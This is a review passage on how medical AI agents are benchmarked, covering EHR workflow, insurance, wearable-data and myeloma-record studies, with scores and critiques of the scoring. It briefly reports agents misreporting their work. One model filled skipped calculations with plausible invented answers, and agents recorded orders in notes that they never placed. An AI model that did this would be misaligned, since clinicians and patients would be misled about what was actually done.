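The agents in CliniCARE-Bench only had to read a record and reach a verdict. In a workflow test, an agent must also complete a task in a simulated system, such as placing an order, writing a treatment plan or sending a request to an insurer. It can therefore fail even when it correctly identifies what should be done.

### MedAgentBench is nearly solved

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) introduced the virtual EHR that Zhan and colleagues later used for fault injection. Software reads and writes its records through FHIR, a standard that commercial hospital systems also support. The benchmark has 300 tasks written by physicians and 100 patient profiles with 785,000 records, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025). Some tasks require the agent to retrieve a fact from the record,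 and others require it to record a measurement or place an order. The agent has one attempt at each task, with up to eight rounds. Of the 12 models in the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 scored highest, at 69.7%, and the small Mistral 7B scored lowest, at 4.0%.

Scores are now far higher. The table combines results for several models from *Cura 1T* (2026), a report on a specialised healthcare model, with results for a revised harness cited in *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests.

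| Model | Harness | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Original | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Cura's | 89.4% |
| Best general-purpose model in Cura's comparison | Cura's | 93.7% |
| Cura 1T, as released | Cura's | 94.0% |
| Cura 1T, version trained for this test | Cura's | 97.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Revised | 91.0% |
| GPT-4.1 with memory | Revised | 98.0% |

GPT-4.1 is about a year older than GPT-5.5 but scored higher, so the harness must account for much of the difference. The revised harness has new instructions, worked examples and tools that replace hand-written web requests. Its developers also knew which errors agents had made in the first study, so the 98.0% score may overstate how well the same agent would handle new tasks.

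The remaining failures are often clerical. In *Cura 1T*, the untrained model often chose the right clinical action but wrote an order that the server rejected because a required field was missing or a code was wrong. Training on examples of such orders helped raise the model's score from 84.7% to 97.3%.

### Finding a value, averaging it and acting on it

*ART* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) uses 600 tasks generated from hospital data to test three steps separately, since an overall score doesn't show which step went wrong.

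| Step | Example | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Find the latest clotting-time result | 100% | 100% |
| Combining values over time | Average the glucose readings from the past 24 hours | 28% | 64% |
| Conditional rules | Order potassium if the latest result is low | 32% | 38% |

Both models also did poorly on retrieval at first, scoring 42.5% and 54.5%. Agents often failed to sort the results, a navigation error that led them to read an old value as the latest one. Adding an explicit "sort by date" instruction raised both scores to 100%.

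Averaging is harder because the agent must also decide which readings belong. Suppose someone asks at 10:00 on Tuesday for a patient's average glucose over the past 24 hours, and the record contains these readings:

| Time | Mon 09:30 | Mon 11:00 | Mon 18:00 | Tue 02:00 | Tue 08:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 310 | 260 | 220 | 180 | 160 |

The window opens at 10:00 on Monday, which excludes the first reading:

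(260 + 220 + 180 + 160) / 4 = 205

An agent that includes the 09:30 reading gets 226, and one that fetches only the latest three readings gets 187. Both calculate the average correctly but use the wrong readings. A third agent might weight each reading by the time until the next one, which gives about 217. This is a reasonable way to average unevenly spaced readings, but the answer would fail ART's exact-match scoring.

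In one conditional task, the agent must review an elderly patient's latest potassium result and order replacement potassium if it is low. The result is 3.0 mEq/L and the normal range is 3.5 to 5.5, so the agent should place an order. A random guess about whether to order would be right about half the time. Success rates of 32% and 38% are lower than that, so some failures probably came from errors other than misjudged thresholds, such as recommending the drug without ordering it. Mantravadi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check the intermediate steps.

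One of their examples also looks mistaken. In an earlier analysis of MedAgentBench, they report that agents wrongly treated potassium values of 2.0 to 2.2 mg/dL as "not low". A potassium of 2.0 in the usual units would be an emergency. The numbers and units fit magnesium, for which such values are usually normal. If the values were for magnesium, the agents were right.

### Newer models on the same kinds of step

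Both models in ART date from 2024. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer agents on 51 clinical calculations using patient records, first split across five tasks and then combined in one. Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 51 correctly both times, while GPT-6 Astra got 47 right the first time and 50 the second. The agents could write and run code and had 1,020 solved examples showing which conventions to follow. With that help, the best models no longer have serious trouble combining values over time.

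Nobody appears to have rerun ART's conditional tasks on these models, but MedAgentBench gives a rough lower limit for their scores on similar tasks. Three of its ten task families depend on a laboratory value or its age. If the families are equal in size, they contain 90 of the 300 tasks. A model that scores 94% fails 18 tasks, so even if all 18 were among those 90, it would complete 72 of them, or 80%. Newer models might do worse on ART because it deliberately includes borderline values. Still, they can evidently apply simple rules far more reliably than the 2024 models did.

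### A specialist's consultation from start to finish

Harder tests require many linked steps. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks adapted from written consultations between primary-care doctors and specialists at Stanford. An agent must search the patient's record, interpret what it finds, place orders and write a note, which takes 27 tool calls on average. The server executes the orders, so graders can inspect the resulting record. The tasks contain 670 checkpoints in total, and an agent must pass every checkpoint in a task to complete it.

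GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46.3% of tasks in a single run, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 31.7%. The published rates make it possible to work out how GPT-5.5's successes were distributed over three runs:

| Successful runs out of three | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 28 | 21 | 13 | 38 |

GPT-5.5 therefore completed 62 tasks at least once but only 28 every time. On about a third of the tasks, it succeeded in some attempts but not all. The paper's pass@3 of 57.4% is lower than 62% because it is an estimate from each task's success rate, not a count.

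Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues call clinical reasoning the main bottleneck, because it accounts for 50.4% of failed checkpoints on average. Action accounts for 18.8%, documentation for 18.4% and retrieval for 12.4%. But these shares depend on how many checkpoints test each skill. In a sample task on the *PhysicianBench* website, three of the six checkpoints test reasoning and one tests each of the other skills. If that mix is typical, reasoning checkpoints fail about as often as the others.

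"Clinical reasoning" also covers a broad range of errors here. In a closer analysis of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the agent rarely reached an outright wrong conclusion. More often, its answer was broadly right but left out a required dose, monitoring plan or warning. In most failures of action, the agent wrote the correct order in its note but never placed it, so a doctor who read only the note would assume that the patient's test had been ordered.

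Much of GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 seems to come from its thoroughness. It made 42 tool calls per task, compared with 25 for Opus 4.6, and it more often reported what the record contained. In one case, Opus 4.6 described a patient as not taking a stomach-acid drug that the record listed. The two models reached wrong conclusions at similar rates.

### Reading scans and searching whole databases

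HealthAgentBench covers a wider range of work, with 75 tasks in nine categories. Agents receive raw files, such as a full CT scan or a hospital database, and choose their own methods. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 57.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both at 50.7%. The lead is five tasks out of 75, with one attempt at each, so it could be due to chance.

| Task | What success requires | Claude Opus 5.5 | Best of six agents |
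|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a chest X-ray report | No significant error remains | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Label abnormalities on a chest CT | Every label correct | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Answer questions about a knee MRI | All six answers correct | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Mark tumour areas on a tissue slide | Close match to the reference | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Pick out the slides that contain tumour | Exactly the right set | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
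| Find planted errors in a database | Every required error found | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Clinical calculations | Every answer correct | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Predict new diagnoses | At least as good as a reference model | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Predict cancer survival | Better than two standard models | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Opus 5.5 completed 20 of the 25 tasks without images (80%) but only 23 of the 50 with images (46%). Half of its 32 failures were on tasks with CT or MRI scans. The overall score therefore depends heavily on how many scans the suite contains, and would be a poor predictor of how well an agent manages medicines from a written record.

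Agents opened the CT and MRI files without difficulty and inspected relevant slices, but disagreed with the reference labels. This suggests they had trouble recognising abnormalities, although Liu, Zhang and colleagues note that the software's image display may have contributed. The strict pass rule also makes performance look worse than it is. An agent with an independent 76% chance of getting each MRI question right will get all six right only 19% of the time (0.76⁶).

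Agents fail the database audits for a different reason, probably because they struggle to plan a complete search. They have to find every required error, such as an impossible measurement or conflicting records, in eight tables with more than 800,000 rows in total, without being told where to look. Recognising an impossible blood pressure takes little medical skill, and the failed runs often left some kinds of check undone. The three Claude agents did much better on the clinical calculations, where questions directed them to particular data. The three GPT agents passed a smaller share of the calculation tasks than of the audits, but one wrong answer fails a whole calculation task. When the 51 questions were split into separate tasks, these agents answered 40 to 47 correctly.

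### Insurance rules and handoffs

Much administrative work in American health care consists of applying written rules. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this work with 75 tasks in a simulation of 20 healthcare applications. A third of the tasks concern prior authorisation, in which a clinic asks an insurer to approve a treatment before providing it. In another third, the agent reviews such requests for the insurer. In the rest, it acts as a nurse who contacts a patient, completes assessments and writes a care plan.

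The agent must find the relevant rules in a handbook of 1,290 documents, and it can't undo a step after submitting it. A run passes only if it satisfies both a set of fixed checks on the system's final state and a language-model judge. The table shows single-run success for three of the 30 combinations of model and harness.

| Model and harness | Prior authorisation | Insurer's review | Care management | Overall |
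|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 18.7% | 41.3% | 24.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 29.3% | 32.0% | 1.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 14.7% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 7.1% |

The best overall score was 28.0%. GPT-5.5 almost never completed a care-management task, although it led PhysicianBench, where the medicine is at least as demanding, so a lack of medical knowledge probably doesn't explain its failures. The care-management tasks add a live conversation with a simulated patient and a set of required documents, and an error in either can cause the whole task to fail.

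Claude Opus 4.6 was more consistent in the insurer's reviews than in care management. In the reviews, it succeeded at least once in three runs on 44% of tasks and every time on 40%, so it rarely succeeded at a task in one run and failed it in another. In care management, it succeeded at least once on 48% of tasks but every time on only 4%, perhaps partly because the patient's replies varied between runs.

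When agents had to work through all the tasks in a single session, success fell to 3.8%. This result is relevant because staff handle one case after another, but a clinic could avoid the problem by starting a new session for each case. All the models in the comparison date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. Claude Opus 4.7 also generated the cases, which people then worked through and reviewed, and this might have favoured Claude models slightly.

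### The same tasks with a different harness

*MedHarnessBench* (Tang and Wang, 2026) measured the harness's contribution directly. It used 342 tasks from PhysicianBench and two other suites, one of administrative web tasks and one that uses medical images and other tools. Eight models attempted each task with the original harness and with MedHarness, which helps the agent gather evidence, track its progress, recover from errors and confirm its actions. The model, instructions, tools and step limits were the same with both harnesses.

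MedHarness raised pass@3 in 19 of the 24 combinations of model and suite. The size of the effect varied widely:

| Model and suite | Original harness | MedHarness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max, administration | 25.2% | 48.1% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, PhysicianBench | 2.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5, PhysicianBench | 38.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.5, images and tools | 71.0% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4, administration | 26.7% | 10.5% |

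With MedHarness, GPT-5.4 completed more of the individual steps in the administrative tasks (63.3% against 54.3%) but finished far fewer tasks. General-purpose harnesses did not reliably help either. In a smaller test with GPT-5.5, three of them improved pass@3 in only three of nine comparisons.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. On the 20 PhysicianBench tasks in that smaller test, MedHarness raised GPT-5.5's pass@3 from 31.0% to 72.0%, a gain of 41 points, compared with 7 points on all 100 tasks. If both figures come from the same runs, the average on the other 80 tasks fell from about 40% to 38%. The baseline is also uncertain. Tang and Wang report a pass@3 of 38.0% for GPT-5.5 with PhysicianBench's original harness, while Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues report 57.4% for the same model and tasks. This unexplained difference is larger than the 7-point gain from MedHarness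 on all 100 tasks.

### Procedures that nobody specified

Agents sometimes fail because the instructions leave out information they need. A hospital database may have no column for sepsis or for the stage of a kidney injury. Researchers calculate such variables from raw measurements, using conventions about time windows, units and missing values that the database doesn't contain. *M4Bench* (Ill, Al Attrach and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps to write these conventions down.

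Agents using GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.5 calculated 28 sets of variables, with and without a written procedure that two clinicians had reviewed. The score for each column of results is

correct values / (expected rows + extra rows + duplicate rows)

and the reward for a task is the average over its columns. An agent that gets 90 of 100 expected values right but also returns 20 patients who don't belong scores 90/120, or 75%.

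The written procedures raised the average reward by 0.136 and improved results on 26 of the 28 tasks. The content of the procedures seems to explain most of this gain. On eight tasks, a plain statement of the clinical rules raised the reward by 0.162, and the full procedure, which also explained where to find the data, added only another 0.024. Giving agents a procedure for the wrong task did not help.

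Only 25 of 280 runs (8.9%) passed every check when the agents were given procedures, compared with 13 of 280 (4.6%) without them. The procedures barely changed which rows the agents returned. Missing specifications therefore explain many wrong values, but most runs still failed at least one check after the agent had been told what to do.

M4Bench marks an answer wrong if it differs from the result of widely used research code, but the reviewing clinicians found weaknesses in that code. For example, when calculating SOFA, a score of organ failure, the code counts an organ with no measurements as healthy. An agent that more cautiously left the score blank would lose marks. ART's tasks have a similar but smaller problem, because "average" and "clinically low" each allow more than one reasonable answer.

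### Success rates and severity

A success rate counts every failure equally. The expected harm from an agent also depends on what each kind of failure does to a patient:

expected harm per task = Σ_j P(failure of type j) × harm from type j

Suppose two agents have the same success rate, each failing 6% of tasks. The first agent's failures are all omitted follow-up dates, but the second gives a tenfold overdose in one of every hundred tasks.

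PhysicianBench's sample task shows how a grader can give such failures the same result. A patient whose adrenal glands produce too little hormone reports worsening fatigue, and the agent must review the treatment. The last checkpoint requires a complete written plan with no unsafe recommendation, such as fludrocortisone for a form of the disease that doesn't require it. A plan without a follow-up date and a plan with the wrong drug both fail this checkpoint, and either failure is enough to fail the task. In the published example, Claude Opus 4.6 passed two of the six checkpoints and failed the task, as it would have if it had passed five.

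A low score can also hide invented answers. When Claude Opus 5 received HealthAgentBench's 51 calculations in one task, its correct answers fell from 48 to 27. It had left 24 calculations undone and filled the gaps with the most common answers from the solved examples. The pass rule treats a plausible invented number the same as a blank, although only the blank would show the user that the work was unfinished.

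*How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather, 2026) argues for assessing the safety of an agent's process as well as its final output. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *Same Patient, Different Order*. They ran 50 MedAgentBench tasks five times each with identical inputs and compared the orders the agent placed. With Llama-3.1-8B at a setting that allows varied output, the orders differed between runs in all 43 tasks where the agent placed any. In 28 of these tasks, the agent changed a dose, a recorded value or the item ordered, and in 26 it placed an order in some runs but not in others.

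The benchmark marked all five runs as failures in 22 of the 43 tasks. Some orders went to an address that the record server would have rejected, but the agent received a success message from the test environment. These rates come from a small model with the original harness and don't carry over to leading models. The scoring problem still applies to leading models, because a pass-or-fail verdict doesn't distinguish an order that never reached the record from one for the wrong dose.

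## Tests of long-term health management

Workflow tests end once the agent places its orders or writes its plan, and even the care-management tasks in χ-Bench cover one case at a time. A health-management agent supports a person over weeks or years, using records, wearable data and past conversations. For the person taking ramipril, it might track weight, steps, heart rate and potassium results, and answer questions such as "Has my resting heart rate improved since I started exercising?"

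Such questions are hard because the data change in quality and meaning over time. A smartwatch records nothing while it charges, its readings can be wrong, and the medication dose stored in the agent's memory may be out of date. A new habit may take weeks to affect a measurement, and by then other things have changed too.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ESL-Bench*, built such delays into the records of 100 synthetic people, each with one to five years of daily readings, occasional test results and a log of events such as illnesses or new diets. A language model wrote the people's profiles and events, and equations produced the daily readings. Suppose an event starts on day s and ends on day f, takes r days to reach nearly its full effect β, and takes d days to fade. It changes a measurement on day t by β × g(t), where

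g(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(6/r)(t − s − r/2))) during the event

g(t) = exp(−(3/d)(t − f)) for d days afterwards

For example, suppose regular jogging lowers someone's resting heart rate by 6 beats per minute, with r = 14 and d = 21. The effect is 0.9 beats after three days, 3 after a week and 5.7 after two weeks. A week after the person stops, 2.2 beats of the effect remain. An agent that compared the first week of jogging with the week before would find a drop of about 1.5 beats, a quarter of the full effect, and might conclude that jogging hardly helps. About nine events, including long-running habits, are also active on a typical day, so their effects overlap.

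### Databases, tools and memory retrieval

Li, Liu and colleagues wrote 100 questions about each person, of five types. Lookup questions ask for a single fact, trend questions ask about change over time, and comparison questions set one period or event against another. Anomaly questions ask about abnormal results, and explanation questions ask which events caused a change. The researchers compared three designs:

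- Models with ordinary tools choose how to look up, search and read the data.
- Database agents send structured requests that filter, join and average records.
- Memory retrieval, here a system called HippoRAG, stores the record as linked passages and fetches those that seem most relevant to the question.

| Design and model | Lookup | Trend | Comparison | Anomaly | Explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
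| Ordinary tools, Gemini 3 Flash | 73.5% | 94.8% | 74.4% | 64.3% | 25.3% | 62.9% |
| Ordinary tools, GPT-5.4 | 52.3% | 76.5% | 32.0% | 75.7% | 17.9% | 49.2% |
| Database agent (Theta General), GPT-5.4 | 73.8% | 70.0% | 67.0% | 66.1% | 26.4% | 57.9% |
| Database agent (Theta Smart Expert), GPT-5.4 | 81.8% | 35.0% | 67.7% | 43.8% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Memory retrieval (50 passages), GPT-5.4 | 67.7% | 38.0% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 17.9% | 37.7% |

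With the same model, database agents beat memory retrieval by 10 to 20 points, and by far more on comparisons. Comparing two fortnights requires the entries for 28 specific days, but their wording doesn't resemble the question, so retrieval by similarity has trouble finding them. A database query can select them by date and average their values. Retrieval by similarity can also confuse measurements with similar names. In one case, HippoRAG fetched a passage about diastolic blood pressure for a question that depended on systolic pressure, and the model added an event to its answer that didn't belong.

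The advantage of database agents over ordinary tools is less certain. The three Theta versions differ in their instructions, and the version with the most specialised instructions scored lower than GPT-5.4 with ordinary tools. Gemini 3 Flash with ordinary tools scored higher than all of them. The Theta agents also appear to be the researchers' own, since the researchers have Theta Health email addresses. The results support giving agents exact access to records, but do not favour a particular way of doing so.

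An agent with tools can still choose the wrong dates. When asked to compare heart rate during an event with the 14 days before it, GPT-5.2 counted back from the event's end instead of its start. For the jogger, both periods would then cover days of jogging, so the agent would find little change. Li, Liu and colleagues found this kind of error repeatedly in models with ordinary tools.

No system exceeded 31% on explanation questions. Scores were low both because an answer that fails an exact check gets no credit and because overlapping effects are hard to separate. This part of the test needs synthetic data because nobody would know the correct ranking of causes for a real person. The simulated effects are simpler and more regular than real ones, so real causes would probably be harder for an agent to identify.

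### Combining weeks of real data

Real records pose similar problems. *LifeAgentBench* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 22,573 questions about the diet, sleep, activity and emotions of 100 real people, using about a month of data. It tested 13 models both by putting the person's data in the prompt and by having the model write a database query and answer from the result.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest both with data in the prompt (58.9%) and with a database (55.7%). Models did worst when they had to calculate statistics over a period. In the researchers' detailed analysis, average accuracy on these questions was 5.7% with data in the prompt and 15.3% with a database. Average accuracy also fell when questions needed data from all four areas of life instead of one, from 41.5% to 23.4% with data in the prompt and from 30.8% to 9.6% with a database.

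Finding the right data was the main difficulty. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's queries ran successfully for 89.5% of questions, but only 56.2% of those queries returned all the necessary evidence. When they did, the model answered correctly 90.8% of the time. The share of questions that it answered correctly from complete evidence was therefore

0.895 × 0.562 × 0.908 ≈ 46%

It scored 55.7%, so about 10 percentage points came from questions it answered correctly without all the evidence. Some of these may have needed only part of the evidence, and others may have been lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, but an accuracy score doesn't show which.

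Tian and colleagues also tested their own agent, LifeAgent, which splits a question into steps, retrieves data for each and uses fixed tools for the arithmetic. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, LifeAgent averaged 40.2% on the hardest groups of questions, compared with 9.4% when the same model wrote a database query. It still scored only 24.7% on questions about statistics over a period.

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WearableQA*, used longer records, with up to 500 days of daily measurements from each of 200 real users. They kept the device noise in the data. Each of the 4,084 questions has ten options, so guessing would score 10%, and 14 models scored between 19.6% and 72.9%. All but the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better at interpreting health data than at calculating from it. Letting GPT-5.4 run Python code removed that weakness:

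| | Overall | Calculating | Interpreting | One signal | Several signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.2% | 45.0% | 63.5% | 59.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.4 with Python | 71.3% | 72.9% | 68.1% | 63.8% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no tools | 72.9% | 75.4% | 67.8% | 72.4% | 73.2% |

Showing GPT-5.4 the data as charts lowered its score to 36.6% or less, so a picture of the trend is no substitute for calculation.

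Without code, some models seemed to rely on general knowledge instead of the person's data. GPT-5.4 correctly judged how strongly two signals were related in 63.2% of cases when the link was predictable, as with steps and active calories. It was correct in 15.0% of cases when an equally strong link was apparent only from the person's own measurements, as with resting heart rate and stress. The second figure comes from a small sample, but the gap suggests that such a model may describe a typical person instead of the user.

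### How missing days can change the advice

Suppose the person with heart failure has an exercise plan that says to lengthen their daily walk once they average 5,000 steps a day over a week. On Sunday evening, they ask the agent whether it is time. The watch has recorded:

| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,200 | 5,800 | 0 | 6,000 | 0 | 5,400 | 1,900 |

The watch sat on its charger on Wednesday and Friday, and its battery ran out on Sunday morning. With x_d for the steps on day d, and w_d = 1 if the agent counts that day and 0 if it doesn't, the average is

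Σ w_d x_d / Σ w_d

The advice depends on which days count:

| Treatment of the gaps | Average | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Count all seven days | 25,300 / 7 = 3,614 | Keep the present walk |
| Leave out Wednesday and Friday | 25,300 / 5 = 5,060 | Lengthen the walk |
| Leave out Sunday as well | 23,400 / 4 = 5,850 | Lengthen the walk |
| Leave out Sunday, and count 500 steps on each of the other two days because the person was ill at home | 24,400 / 6 = 4,067 | Keep the present walk and ask about the illness |

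The arithmetic is correct in every row. The right choice depends on why the watch recorded so little, which can't be determined from the step counts. Missing heart-rate readings would suggest the person wasn't wearing the watch, but only the person can explain what they were doing. So the agent should ask before recommending a longer walk, especially because feeling too ill to walk could be a sign of worsening heart failure.

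ESL-Bench, LifeAgentBench and WearableQA largely avoid this problem. Li, Liu and colleagues' simulation doesn't include periods when people take their devices off, and Tian and colleagues dealt with missing and abnormal values before writing their questions. Lee and colleagues kept noisy data but excluded many questions with unstable answers. For questions about patterns they had found in the data, the answer had to stay the same when any single day was removed and reappear in at least 80% of 30 random resamples. These rules make the official answers more reliable, but they exclude cases where an agent should recognise that the data can't settle the question.

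### Sensor tools that fail

Zhu and colleagues tested a more obvious kind of gap with VitalAgent, their own system for heart signals from wearable devices. They asked it 240 questions about the current stretch of real sensor data and replaced some critical tool results with failures. They then removed either the step that checks results or the ability to replan when a check fails.

| Tool failure rate | Full system | Without checking | Without replanning |
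|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| 15% | 78% | 75% | 78% |
| 30% | 78% | 71% | 73% |
| 50% | 70% | 65% | 67% |

At a failure rate of 30%, the system lost 9 points without checking and 1 point with both safeguards, so the safeguards recovered most of the loss. At 50%, it lost 15 points without checking and 9 with both, so they recovered about two-fifths. These proportions are rough because a difference of 5 points is only 12 questions and the researchers used a single fixed pattern of failures.

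The experiment used outright failures, much like the timeouts in the tests on hospital records, rather than false readings that look normal. On the full test set, without added failures, the system made a second plan for only 0.4% of questions. About three-quarters of its wrong answers came from runs in which the tools had worked. It correctly answered 86.0% of questions about the present, but 55.7% of those about longer periods. Common errors included picking the wrong peak heart rate and misjudging stress, for which it had no suitable tool.

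VitalAgent can also monitor a signal continuously and raise alerts about atrial fibrillation. Zhu and colleagues tested this on 90.2 hours of real recordings containing 47 episodes. A specialised heart-rhythm model produced only 0.2 false alerts an hour, but the system issued a new alert in just 12 episodes. In 21 others, it confirmed the abnormal rhythm but issued no new alert because an earlier one was still open.

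Adding simple heartbeat rules and a language model to judge urgency raised the number of episodes with a new alert to 15, but false alerts rose to 3.9 an hour. The heartbeat rules caused most of that increase. Few people would tolerate that rate, which is more than 90 false alerts a day, and those who did might start to ignore them.

### Values that go out of date

A sensor reading or dose that was correct when recorded can also become misleading later. *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated conversations with 20 users over 90 days each. The users' diagnoses, drugs and laboratory values came from real patients in MIMIC-IV. Their jobs and habits were fictional, and a language model wrote their daily messages.

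In one kind of test, a user's medication changes on day 12 and the user asks for the current dose on day 45. The simulated users also misreport numbers, which the agent should correct, and mention critical readings that need a quick response. The researchers built an agent, HealthJev, that stores lasting facts, reusable procedures and details of individual conversations separately, with different rules for updating each. They compared it with three other memory systems and an agent without memory, all running on the same model. A second language model scored each day from 0 to 1.

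| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| HealthJev | 0.668 |
| MemoryBank | 0.634 |
| Mem0 | 0.593 |
| No memory | 0.510 |
| Memp | 0.502 |

Three of the four memory systems outperformed the agent without memory, but Memp, which is designed to remember procedures, did no better. The benefit therefore depends on the kind of memory.

The scores don't show how well any agent handled outdated values, misreported numbers or critical readings, because Li, Deng and colleagues combined these with recall, privacy and general helpfulness and published only the total. Only 180 of the 4,680 user goals directly test outdated values, and they can affect at most 180 of the 1,800 days. An agent could therefore give the old value every time and lose no more than 0.1 from its average across all 1,800 days. The number of wrong doses would be more informative for someone whose cardiologist has doubled their ramipril.

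HealthJev's lead over MemoryBank is also less certain than the published significance test suggests, because the test treats the 1,800 days as independent when they come from only 20 users. HealthJev scored higher for 15 of those users. If the two agents were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Also, no human rated the conversations.

### Forecasting mood, stress and anxiety

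An agent that follows someone for months might notice signs of distress before the person reports them. Wu, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *BALMS*, tested this with real phone and watch data from three earlier studies. Without training on the task, agents had to predict people's own ratings of their mood, stress or anxiety. The measure was the mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and reported ratings:

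MAE = (1/N) Σ |predicted − reported|

The researchers compared five models in four existing designs, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, for 40 combinations. The baseline always predicted the average rating in the training data, without using the sensor data.

| | Mood | Stress | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict the average | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Best of the 40 combinations | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

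The agents beat the baseline in only 12 of 120 comparisons, nine of them on mood. The baseline had an advantage because it used each study's typical rating, which the agents had to guess. The models were also small or fairly old, and the strongest was Claude Haiku 4.5. Stronger models might do better, but these results give little reason to trust an agent's forecast of someone's mental state.

More data did not reliably improve predictions. With Qwen2.5-14B, putting a longer history in the prompt made them worse. When the agent retrieved only past days similar to the present one, a longer history reduced its error by about 29% for stress and 9% for anxiety. Memory retrieval did badly in ESL-Bench because most questions there needed exact dates and calculations, whereas a forecast can benefit from a few similar days. In the anxiety data, the watch's summaries of sleep and activity alone often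 worked as well as or better than the same summaries combined with phone data.

### Specialised roles

Google's Personal Health Agent gives data science, health expertise and coaching to separate agents (Yang, 2026, *A Task-Oriented Multi-Agent Framework for Complex Wearable Health Analysis*). In *WEQA*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) used real sensor data to compare a multi-agent system based on this design with a single agent that writes and runs code, and with their own system, WEQA, in which one model chooses among specialised health tools. All three ran on Gemini 3 Flash.

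| System | Short-term questions | Long-term calculations | Long-term trends and links | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent with code | 64.8% | 56.6% | 80.9% | 41,902 |
| Multi-agent system | 72.0% | 54.2% | 67.7% | 32,341 |
| WEQA | 95.6% | 94.0% | 95.1% | 10,490 |

The multi-agent system answered more short-term questions correctly than the single agent and used 23% fewer tokens, which is evidence that specialised roles can help. But its wrong answers were further off, making its average numerical error on those questions about five times as large. It also scored 13 points lower on questions about long-term trends and links. Information lost in handoffs between agents may be one reason. These questions have fixed answers, so they don't test coaching, where a separate agent might be more useful.

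Yang's own system offers some evidence on that point. It uses separate agents to retrieve data, analyse it and give advice. In a test with synthetic records, its retrieval agent answered 98.3% of 1,500 questions correctly, compared with 97.9% for a single model given the whole record, and used less than half as many tokens. The full system's answers scored higher for trustworthiness and transparency, but its advice was not consistently more actionable. Yang didn't test the system with individual parts removed, so the token savings may come from retrieving only the relevant dates rather than from dividing the work among agents.

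## Studies with real records, clinicians and patients

Very little evidence from practice concerns agents that act on their own. In a review from November 2026, Ardic found mostly technical validation, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual papers, with little prospective evaluation in routine care. The studies that come closest to practice involve these systems:

| System | What it does | Is it an agent? | Who checks its output |
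|---|---|---|---|
| Myeloma agent (Munich) | Answers questions from past records | Yes | Researchers, after the event |
| AMIE (Boston) | Interviews patients before an appointment | Yes, but it has no tools or access to records | A doctor watching live, then the patient's clinician |
| AI Consult (Kenya) | Comments on clinicians' notes during a visit | No | The treating clinician |
| Chatbots for the public (Oxford trial) | Answer people's questions about medical scenarios | No | Only the person asking |
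| Doctronic (Utah) | Recommends prescription renewals | Yes, for one narrow task | A doctor, before the pharmacy receives anything |

### Twenty-five years of myeloma records

Multiple myeloma is a cancer of the bone marrow that doctors often treat with one drug combination after another over many years. The choice of the next treatment can depend on dozens of earlier documents. *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 811 patients at a Munich hospital, which contain 44,962 documents and about 1.3 million laboratory values.

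The researchers sampled 100 patients and wrote five questions about each. Two oncologists answered every question independently, and a senior haematologist settled their disagreements, which left 469 questions with a reference answer. Of these, 200 could be answered from a single record, for example whether the patient currently takes a certain drug. Another 179 required combining documents from different dates, for example to list every period of treatment with a drug. The remaining 90 required applying a set of criteria, such as those for CAR-T therapy, a treatment with modified immune cells.

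The agent first chooses relevant instructions from a library of 42 "skills". It then plans its searches, runs them in up to eight rounds and keeps a list of what is still missing. Some skills deal with contradictory records. For example, a later document overrides an earlier one, and a note that a patient received a treatment overrides a plan to give it. Simpler methods either retrieved passages repeatedly until they seemed sufficient or put as much of the record as possible in the prompt. All of them used GPT-OSS-120B. The table shows agreement with the reference answers.

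| Method | All questions | Questions applying criteria | Ten longest records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record in the prompt | 75.8% | 55.7% | 61.8% |
| Repeated retrieval | 75.7% | 56.8% | 65.1% |
| Repeated retrieval with the skill library | 79.0% | 61.4% | 66.6% |
| Agent with the skill library | 80.1% | 66.9% | 76.9% |

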